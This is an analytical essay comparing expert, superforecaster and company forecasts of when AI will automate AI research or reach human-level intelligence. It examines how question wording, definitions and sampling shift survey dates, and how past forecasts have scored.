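If AI agents could do 80% of the work instantly, the whole process would be only five times as fast, because people would still need their usual time for the remaining 20%. With 95% automated, it would be twenty times as fast. The fewer tasks people keep, the more each one limits the overall speed. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude's sessions are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a human.

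This is a good argument that companies will want to automate the last tasks, but a much weaker one that they will be able to, because the formula doesn't measure how hard those tasks are to automate. Researchers could automate 95% of their work and then take twenty years to automate the other 5%.

Handoff also differs somewhat from human-level research ability. A company could have a system as good as its researchers and still keep people in charge, for safety or because regulators insist. It could also hand over decisions too early, to a system that makes them worse than people did. The company leaders whom Pistillo and colleagues quote admit that they don't yet know how to reach self-improving AI safely. The companies also give no probabilities for their dates of 2027 and 2028, so we can't tell whether a company sees a 50% or a 90% chance of meeting a 2028 date, or set it as a goal to motivate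 staff. Companies have some power to meet the dates they give, while ESPAI's respondents mostly don't.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* has a similar schedule. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes it as a progression in which AI systems begin 2027 able to do research tasks under human direction, then run open-ended research by themselves, and finally improve themselves faster than people can follow. The starting point is close to what OpenAI claims to have reached in September 2026. The scenario describes only one way events could go, so it would be a mistake to read 2027 as a median estimate.

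The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more guarded. It says that trend extrapolations suggest research-level performance across specialised scientific fields within the next few years, but that experts disagree about the timing. It also warns that some abilities arrive suddenly. For example, language models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, and a forecaster following the earlier trend would have missed this improvement.

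Field and colleagues wanted to know why researchers disagree, so they interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest came from nonprofits and other companies. The interviewers asked how AI might automate AI research, what might hinder it and what evidence would change the person's mind, but they did not produce an average date.

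Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, takes over parts of a research project and then runs the whole project. They disagreed about whether there are major obstacles along the way. Researchers at frontier companies mostly thought gradual improvement would be enough, whereas academics more often thought new ideas would be needed. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with them to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones.

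A scientist at a frontier company gave the most specific date. He assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every four months and thought that a horizon of 40 hours might need another five doublings. That would take 20 months, until around spring 2027. The sceptics in this sample often doubted that AI would manage the last step but were fairly optimistic about near-term progress. One doctoral student, for example, doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, but expected AI to find significantly better ways of training models within a year or two.

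The divide may exist because company researchers know more. A former company researcher said that people inside remember what models could do two and four years ago, and which arguments from then proved false. Or company researchers may be selected and rewarded for believing in fast progress, since believers join these companies and investors like to hear about it. Academics face pressures too. One told Field and colleagues that anybody who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

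The former company researchers have inside knowledge but no longer draw a company salary. If inside knowledge alone explained their old colleagues' views, the former researchers should mostly share them. The former researchers had mixed views on how clear the path is, but there were only four of them, and some people may leave these companies because they already disagree.

A bigger problem is that the sample will contain many people who already took the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed came from literature searches for terms like "recursive self-improvement", related workshops, personal contacts and recommendations. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Such a sample is more useful for learning people's reasons than for counting how many people hold them. Still, the divide supports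 the suspicion that ESPAI gives later dates than the whole field would, because it misses many frontier researchers.

### From automated research to faster progress

ESPAI has also asked about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that build better AI systems speed up progress enormously. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances were about even, and 50% thought it was unlikely or quite unlikely.

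The same respondents gave a median chance of 20% that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of HLMI, and 80% that it would do so within thirty years. These answers are ten years old and come from people who thought HLMI was 45 years away.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more precise version of the question in a pilot study, which METR reported soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. They estimated the chance that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

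Effective compute combines computing power and better algorithms in one number. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Because this growth compounds, tripling its pace means cubing the yearly growth factor. If g is the average yearly factor from 2018 to 2024, effective compute grew by a factor of g⁶ over those six years, and matching that in two years would require a yearly factor of g³. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would now have to grow a thousandfold a year.

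The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The deadline may partly explain these low figures, since a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by about the start of 2027. Both groups thought that a rapid increase in physical computing power was unlikely and that the acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after a model's initial training.

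The participants then imagined several results of future tests and forecast again. When they assumed that AI systems had done better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' went from 20% to 20.5%. Almost all of the convergence METR describes therefore came from the superforecasters. The experts may already have expected AI to pass such a test, or they may have thought that passing it wouldn't be enough.

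Neither group changed its forecasts much when supposing that AI had beaten humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day. Many participants expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. The experts changed their forecasts much more when supposing that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case they thought the threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

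The two groups disagreed most about four extreme events METR asked about, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when asked to suppose a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts tended to assume that such an acceleration meant AGI, and that AGI would transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to slow change.

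METR calls the results only suggestive, which is about right. The median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth, so one changed answer could move it noticeably. The eight people also weren't typical AI researchers, since all of them had experience forecasting AI trends. METR later estimated that benchmark scores at Anthropic had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That estimate is a useful comparison but doesn't settle the question, because it falls short of a threefold acceleration, covers one company and measures benchmark scores rather than effective compute.

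### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Definitions explain part of the gap between the companies' 2027 or 2028 and LEAP's 2050. The companies' milestone covers only AI research, while LEAP's AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation and must also be commercially available. The availability condition could matter a great deal, because a system that met all of LEAP's other conditions wouldn't count until customers could buy it. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research for internal use.

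So a person could consistently expect automated AI research in 2028 and LEAP's AGI in 2050. She might think AI research is unusually easy to automate because experiments run on computers and give quick results, while a drug can take years of laboratory work to test. But she would also have to believe that other office work would take two more decades to automate, even with automated researchers working on the problem, which is an odd belief for anyone who expects automated research to make AI progress much faster. Most of the gap between the two dates probably comes from a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

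LEAP's date for AGI is 2050, eight years later than ESPAI's 2042 date for HLMI, and the gap grows to about fifteen years without the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. Going by the definitions, LEAP's date should be the earlier one, because HLMI includes physical tasks and has to be cheaper than human workers, which makes it harder to reach than LEAP's AGI in most respects. LEAP does require a product on sale and agreement from a majority of panelists, which might account for a few years of the gap. The rest must come from who answered, how the organisers asked and how they combined the answers.

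The Cybernews survey is the clearest case of a definition bringing the date forward. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. The best models of 2026 arguably meet this definition already, depending on how wide the range has to be, but they clearly do not meet the definition of HLMI. The survey's definition of recursive self-improvement was similarly generous. It required an AI system to help create a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with less human intervention. Of the respondents, 26.2% thought this already existed, although Anthropic, which uses a stricter definition, had written a few months earlier that it was not there yet.

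Some disagreement survives even when everyone has the same definition, as Sarma and colleagues also concluded. The best example is LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks. There is one benchmark, one success rate and one organisation doing the measuring, yet the public's median is nine years later than the superforecasters'. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees the same definitions and still found company researchers and academics on different sides. In the METR pilot, the organisers worked hard to pin down what a threefold acceleration meant, and the answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. (They did see signs that some participants had understood the terms differently, so even there the wording may deserve some of the blame.)

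The 56-year gap between the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) must come mostly from how the organisers put the question. Both dates come from one survey of one population of researchers, taken in one month, so differences in inside knowledge can't explain much of the gap. Nor can the definitions, which set almost the same standard.

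## Why do the answers change with the wording?

In ESPAI's 2023 round, the gap between HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116) was even wider, at 69 years, although the two dates should nearly coincide. The individual answers from that round are public, so anyone can see how much the wording changed them.

Adamczewski lists the median answers before anyone fitted or averaged a curve. The answers in years come from the fixed-probabilities format, and the percentages come from the fixed-years format:

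| What respondents had to estimate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

In every row, people expected HLMI sooner than FAOL. Their answers also differed between the two question formats, and the two effects can add up. The typical HLMI respondent in the fixed-probabilities group expected a 90% chance of HLMI within 50 years, while the typical FAOL respondent in the fixed-years group expected a 10% chance of FAOL in the same period. Both groups were random samples of the same researchers and were forecasting almost the same event.

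### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but they mention some differences that might matter. For example, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People forecasting FAOL could allow for wars or pandemics, which would make their dates later.

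It is hard to believe that respondents expected enough disasters to explain the gap between their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). On the published curves, HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047, while FAOL has only a 20% chance by 2051. For disruption alone to explain this, respondents would on average have to put the chance of a disaster derailing science by the middle of the century at 60% or more.

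The two groups had also just been thinking about different things. The FAOL group first forecast when machines could take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and forecast that as well. So when they reached the FAOL question, they had a particular hard job in mind, and FAOL can't arrive until machines can do the hardest job. The HLMI group had no such prompt. "Every task" includes the hardest tasks too, but some people may have pictured an ordinary one.

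Many respondents picked jobs similar to their own. When Grace and colleagues sorted the suggestions into standard occupational categories, computer and mathematical work came first with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners got 56, management 49, and the arts, media and sports 39. The respondents may be right that research will be automated last, but they may also just know the difficulties of their own work better than those of other people's work.

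Picturing the hardest job probably doesn't fully explain the late dates either, because some single jobs also got late dates. The average forecasts put HLMI earlier than the automation of surgeons or of AI researchers. Taken literally, these forecasts mean that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, yet couldn't do the work of one profession. This suggests that the word "occupation" brings later dates by itself. Perhaps people think of a job as more than a bundle of tasks, because somebody has to decide what needs doing and take responsibility for it. Asking about an occupation may also have made the date for "AI researcher" later.

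The survey also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues extended each person's rate in a straight line and got a median of 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because the median respondent had worked in the area for five years, and human-level performance in one area is much less than human-level performance at everything.

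People who cite the survey rarely mention any of this, and six of the seven papers in Adamczewski's count gave only the HLMI date. The sample is tiny (he looked at the first two pages of Google Scholar results), but if the milestone in each of those six had been chosen by coin toss, all six would have given HLMI only one time in 64. Three of the six have catastrophic or existential risk in their titles, and an early date suits that subject. A more innocent explanation is that the survey paper's abstract gives the HLMI date first. Someone who read only those six papers would not learn that the same researchers, in the same month, also gave a date in the next century.

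### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The format of the question moved the HLMI date by 17 years. In 2023, the average curve reached 50% in 2040 for the fixed-probabilities group and in 2057 for the fixed-years group, although both groups came from the same population and were given the same definition of HLMI. The published date of 2047 falls between the two because Grace and colleagues combined the groups, which were nearly equal in size (875 and 837 people).

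People asked when the chance would reach 50% typically said in 20 years. People asked for the chance within 20 years typically said 30%, and they gave 50% only for 40 years. These are raw medians, so curve fitting doesn't explain the difference.

Asking about fixed years also produces later dates for narrower milestones. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, while only about 15% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point that late. The 2016 and 2022 rounds had the same pattern.

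One possible explanation is that the fixed-probabilities format leads respondents to assume the milestone will be reached. To name the year by which the chance reaches 90%, they must imagine a future in which it has very probably happened. They can answer "never", but the wording encourages them to give a year. Respondents asked for the chance within ten years can simply write 0. The years listed could also matter, because a range from 10 to 40 might influence what respondents consider soon.

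Nobody knows which format is more accurate for HLMI, because HLMI has not arrived and neither forecast can be scored yet. Averaging the two forecasts avoids choosing between them. The survey's short-term tasks could provide a test, because respondents forecast those tasks in both formats and some of the dates can already be checked. But the format that did better on folding laundry or writing a pop song might not do better on a question about every human task.

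### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute had a different wording problem when it introduced LEAP in November 2025. One question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could unload a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI could write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks and develop new cures for cancer.

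Panelists estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although panelists had not estimated the chance of each scenario.

These are different quantities. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average expectation for the vote is

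0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%

Her best answer is 27.5%, because the Institute scores her by squared error. But she might instead report the most likely result, which is 10%. Her 25% belief could therefore appear in the data as either number, and a reader who sees only her answer can't infer the belief from it.

Critics pointed this out on a public forum, and by early December the Institute had corrected both the report and its announcement. The corrected sentence says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The Institute had already accepted a smaller criticism, that its summary left out the words "best match". A panelist who votes for "rapid" in 2030 will be choosing the closest of the three descriptions, and some of the things in it may not have happened.

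The correction fixed the report but couldn't fix the answers of panelists who had misread the question. The scenarios ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted that he had answered as though the question were about his own probability. Other panelists probably made the same mistake, since the Institute's own staff mixed up the two quantities while writing the report.

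The odd wording had a sensible reason. The Institute will be able to score these forecasts by counting votes, even though people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true. One of the report's authors also argued that its main findings rest on several questions and don't depend on this one. That seems fair, but the obvious remedy was to ask panelists for both their own probability and their forecast of the vote. LEAP's later AGI question is better worded because it asks for a probability instead of a share of the vote.

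Critics also objected that the slowest scenario already involves a lot of progress and that the form had no option for less. The correction did not address this. One of the report's authors replied that a sceptic could still choose "slow" as the nearest match. Even so, the range of options might shift people's sense of what a moderate forecast looks like. The same author said that some people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved, while one critic thought it described something close to AGI. When readers disagree this much about a scenario, it is hard to say what a vote for any of the three would mean.

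### Extinction risk as "1 in X"

By far the biggest wording effect in these surveys is on estimates of the chance of human extinction. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 5%, or 1 in 20. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

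The follow-up changed two things at once, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. It also doesn't show what the public really thinks. People who have just read about lightning may answer too low, and people given a percentage box may answer too high because anything under 1% feels odd to write.

This effect could mean that the AI researchers' median answer of 5% in ESPAI for extinction or a similar disaster reflects a belief in a far smaller probability. Grace doubts it. She argues that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they too meant tiny probabilities. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once.

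Her first two points are persuasive about typing errors, but less so if the percentage format changes what people think, because a respondent would then sincerely mean 5% on one form and one in several million on another. Grace argues that if rare-event examples reliably led people to give tiny numbers, those who had thought hard about AI risk should have met such examples and lowered their estimates. Instead, their median in the 2023 survey was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because worried people are also more likely to spend time thinking about a risk, a selection effect that Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

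An Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably influenced the experts and superforecasters less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but it is a guess, since neither group took the follow-up.

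Timeline questions should be less vulnerable to this effect because they mostly involve chances between 10% and 90%, and few people would treat "1 in 2" differently from 50%.

### Do researchers have a settled view?

Researchers may hold fairly stable views about when machines will match people, but the surveys may measure those views badly. Each wording would then add its own error, and a better questionnaire could get closer to what researchers believe. Another possibility is that many researchers have no view about dates until they are asked and then make up an answer from whatever is in the survey, so no questionnaire could uncover a date they already had in mind.

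Some of the survey's results suggest that respondents' views are stable. In 2023, half of the people who answered a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research saw an extra example, about bias in AI models, which made no detectable difference to the answers. Answers to the three versions of the question about extinction were also similar, with medians of 5% or 10%.

The median answer was 10% when the question asked about extinction from humans failing to control AI, and 5% when it asked about extinction from AI in general. The first should have been lower, because failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. But the share of people giving at least 10% was similar for both questions, at 51% for the narrow version and 47% for the general one, and the difference could be chance. The median doubled because many people choose round numbers, so this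 small difference was enough to move the middle answer from 5% to 10%.

The timing gaps have the same direction in every round, which is harder to interpret. Each wording may distort a real opinion in a consistent way. It is equally possible that people without an opinion react the same way to the same words each time.

The second reading seems closer to the truth for dates. Loose wording might move a firm opinion by a few years, but it's hard to see how it could turn a 90% chance within 50 years into a 10% chance. Few respondents had thought much about when HLMI would arrive, and the typical answers (5, 20 and 50 years, or 10%, 30% and 50%) look like rough impressions. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable", but he pools the versions anyway because he thinks a survey has to produce a usable result.

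The employee's remark about considered views suggests a test. If the gap between the formats arises because researchers' opinions are unsettled, it should be smaller among those who had thought a great deal about HLMI's timing. If it is just as wide among them, the questions are more likely to be the cause. Only about one respondent in thirteen had thought about it that much, so the comparison would be rough, but anyone could make it with the public, anonymised answers.

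On either reading, averaging across the wordings cancels their errors only if some wordings give dates that are too early and others give dates that are too late by about as much, and nobody knows whether they do. Changes over time are safer to rely on, because the wording has stayed nearly the same from round to round. They show that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, although the survey can't establish how soon. Among people given the fixed-probabilities format, Grace and colleagues found that the expected wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 12 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, after leaving out the most extreme answers (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 17 years). Even the more cautious format gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years that both formats together gave the year before.

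## How accurate have the forecasts been, and whose should count for more?

HLMI has not yet arrived, so researchers have checked older predictions of human-level AI, some of whose dates have passed, and short-range forecasts about single tasks and benchmarks. The famous early predictions expected human-level AI too soon, while recent benchmark forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

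### Early predictions of human-level AI

People have long complained that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if someone had given a range. Of the 62 predictions the pair classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others.

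The usual explanation for why people predict AI in twenty years is that they get credit for working on something important and will probably have moved on before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive at about the end of their own lives, when it might save them from dying. They rejected this theory because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

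Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that expert predictions looked like everyone else's, but this rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that they had read as recording whether the person was an expert. The column apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong later sorted the predictors by occupation. The tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years was real, but much stronger among people who had built a career on AGI. Such predictions made up 54% of the answers from researchers working directly on general AI, 47% from futurists, 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from everyone else.

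Armstrong and Sotala also thought it a bad sign that the remaining predictions resembled the 15 that had already failed. But a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so a 1970 prediction of "a hundred years" could not have been among the 15. No prediction could have come true by then either, because human-level AI had not arrived.

There is better evidence that the earliest predictions were too optimistic. For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries from the same data, which left 65 predictions. All six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter time to AI than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (½ to the power of six).

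Those six people had chosen to speak in public, though, and their colleagues may have been more cautious. In the early 1970s, the AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). The median answer was fifty years, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. That is a longer wait than in most modern surveys, although Michie doesn't seem to have offered any option between twenty and fifty years. In later data too, people who volunteer a prediction give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey.

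Forecasters' bad habit of predicting that AI is twenty years away can still produce a reasonable date. The median year in Armstrong and Sotala's collection of forecasts was 2030. In 2012 that looked like another example of the habit, but it now falls between the companies' dates of 2027 or 2028 and ESPAI's 2042.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. If someone gives an event probability p, her score is (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her overall score is the average across her forecasts, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A 10% forecast for an event that then happens scores 0.81.

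Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts for 32 narrow tasks from the 2016 round of ESPAI, such as folding laundry, writing Python code and winning the World Series of Poker. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of them by February 2023, while the researchers' median answers implied about 9. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures) if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long. Both changes made the score worse, so the researchers as a group predicted neither too early nor too late.

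They were less good at picking which tasks would come first. Levermore rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%. By a count from his list, the one task at 90% had happened, along with three of the seven at 50% and six of the 24 at 10%. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each a 9 in 32 chance would have scored 0.22, hardly worse than the researchers.

This is slightly unfair to the researchers, because many of the 24 forecasts were well above 10% before the rounding. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about the order in which AI would master the tasks. But he shuffled only once, and the average over every possible shuffle is about 0.27. He found that AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. For example, the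 researchers had expected AI to fold laundry years before it could write Python code.

Several of these verdicts are debatable. Levermore's own 90% range for the number of tasks achieved was 7 to 15, and a lab might have achieved more of them in private.

Brier scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions, because anyone can get an excellent score by giving a 2% chance to each of a long list of events that almost never happen. A 2018–19 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus produced an average of 0.146, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), although many of its questions were still unresolved at the time. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored his own predictions about AI at 0.22. Neither score can be used to rank these forecasters against the 0.21, since the questions were different.

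### The benchmarks that came early

The Forecasting Research Institute did give everyone the same list. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Institute published the scores that September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the average probabilities that each group had given to what AI then achieved:

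| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. If the results were independent tests, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' outlook by about 65 to 1. But they aren't independent, since all four came about largely because language models improved faster than people expected. It is fairer to count them as one and a half independent tests, which gives odds of perhaps 5 to 1.

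The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, but there it made their forecasts less accurate. They predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. So the experts may have been more accurate about AI partly because experts tend to be hopeful about their own technology, which helps their accuracy only when the technology does well.

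The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have done slightly better than assuming no change, but they showed no advantage over extending the trend.

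Experts still underestimated AI progress after three years of news about it. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how well the best model would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Institute's report, gives the median expert forecast as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within months of the survey.

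The forecast was too low, since the question cannot now resolve below 33%, but the score is a noisy measure. A comment under the post points out that there were only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel answered, the top four models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could have a true success rate from about 12% to 62%.

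### Do missed benchmarks change the date?

These misses are arguably weak evidence about when AI could match human researchers. A benchmark consists of short problems with known answers, while a researcher has to choose a problem and decide whether months of work on it have succeeded. AI could improve quickly on benchmarks but more slowly at choosing problems and judging results.

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 expected AI to need six years to master the benchmarks and another twenty to become as good as a human researcher, which would happen in 2048. The benchmarks take only three years. If the rest is a separate problem, it still needs twenty years, and her date moves three years earlier, to 2045. But if she was wrong about the general pace of AI, and everything takes half as long as she thought, the rest needs ten years, and her date moves thirteen years earlier, to 2035. She cannot work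 out which revision is right from the benchmark scores alone.

The XPT offers some support for the smaller shift. Participants who did well on the 38 short-range questions had no consistent view of the risks humanity faces by 2100, with every correlation close to zero. This evidence is limited because it concerns risks instead of dates, and because the groups scored so similarly that there was little difference in skill to compare with their views.

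However, forecasters keep moving their dates earlier. A person who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now, so well-judged forecasts should move later about as often as earlier. ESPAI's date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round, but with only three moves, one of them by a single year, the pattern may be due to chance.

The superforecasters' estimates have also risen a lot. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that in 2022 they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave a slightly more than 40% chance that most of their panel would agree by 2050 that AGI exists. Bostrom and the panel may have different standards, but the difference in wording alone probably doesn't explain a doubling in under four years.

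On balance, the forecasting misses justify a somewhat earlier date for AI matching human researchers and, more importantly, a wider range of possible dates. The misses are most informative about the parts of research that resemble the benchmarks, such as writing code and proving theorems.

### Stated and earned confidence

Someone who says "90% by 2028" needs a track record to justify that confidence. In similar past forecasts, the things she called 90% likely should have happened about nine times in ten. Forecasters call a person with such a record well calibrated. If those things happened only six times in ten, she is overconfident, however much she knows about the subject.

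A single surprise is weak evidence that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. If a well-calibrated superforecaster gives an Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, the unlikely outcome should still happen about once in every 43 such forecasts, and this may have been one of those times. But the superforecasters' average probability for the four AI results was only 9.7%, so they had less reason to be confident about AI than their success in other subjects suggested.

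Forecasters can't easily earn confidence in their predictions of when AI will match human researchers. Armstrong and Sotala summarise studies of when experts have good judgment, and the main conditions are that the task repeats and that people quickly find out whether they were right. The arrival of human-level AI research will happen only once. In a follow-up survey of XPT participants, the superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%, and only about 26% of them gave it at least an even chance. Yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years. The dates differ by only two years, so some people must have called AGI unlikely on one question and agreed that it was coming on the other, which means their opinions were less settled than the 13% figure suggests.

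### Choosing the weights

Anyone who combines forecasts has to decide how much each one counts. In the simplest scheme, the pooled probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where p₁ to pₙ are the individual probabilities and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1.

Equal weights are the default, and they are hard to beat when nobody knows who is better. But weighting each person equally can give a very different result from weighting each group equally. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups about a milestone that they also called high-level machine intelligence, but they set a lower bar, requiring it to do most professions as well as a typical person. Three groups had median years of 2048, 2050 and 2050. The fourth, people who had attended conferences on AGI, had a median of 2040. This group had a much higher response rate than the others and supplied 72 of the 170 answers,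 so the published median for all respondents was also 2040. Averaging the four group medians would have given 2047.

Weights could instead depend on performance. The best-known method comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke, who has experts answer calibration questions to which the analyst already knows the answers. For each quantity, the expert gives three values that she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over twenty questions, the truth should fall below her lowest value about once, above her highest about once, and nine times in each of the two ranges between. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated person would stray at least this far from that pattern by luck:

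C = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

Here N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in range i, pᵢ is the share that should have (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. If two true answers fall below her range, two above it, and eight in each of the two middle ranges, she scores 0.62. If five fall in each of the four ranges, she scores 0.00014 and gets almost no weight in the average. Cooke then multiplies C by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, so that nobody can gain weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

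The method depends on the quality of the questions used to test forecasters. For human-level AI research, these would have to be questions about past benchmark scores or others with short deadlines, and forecasters who answer them well may not be good at forecasting decades ahead.

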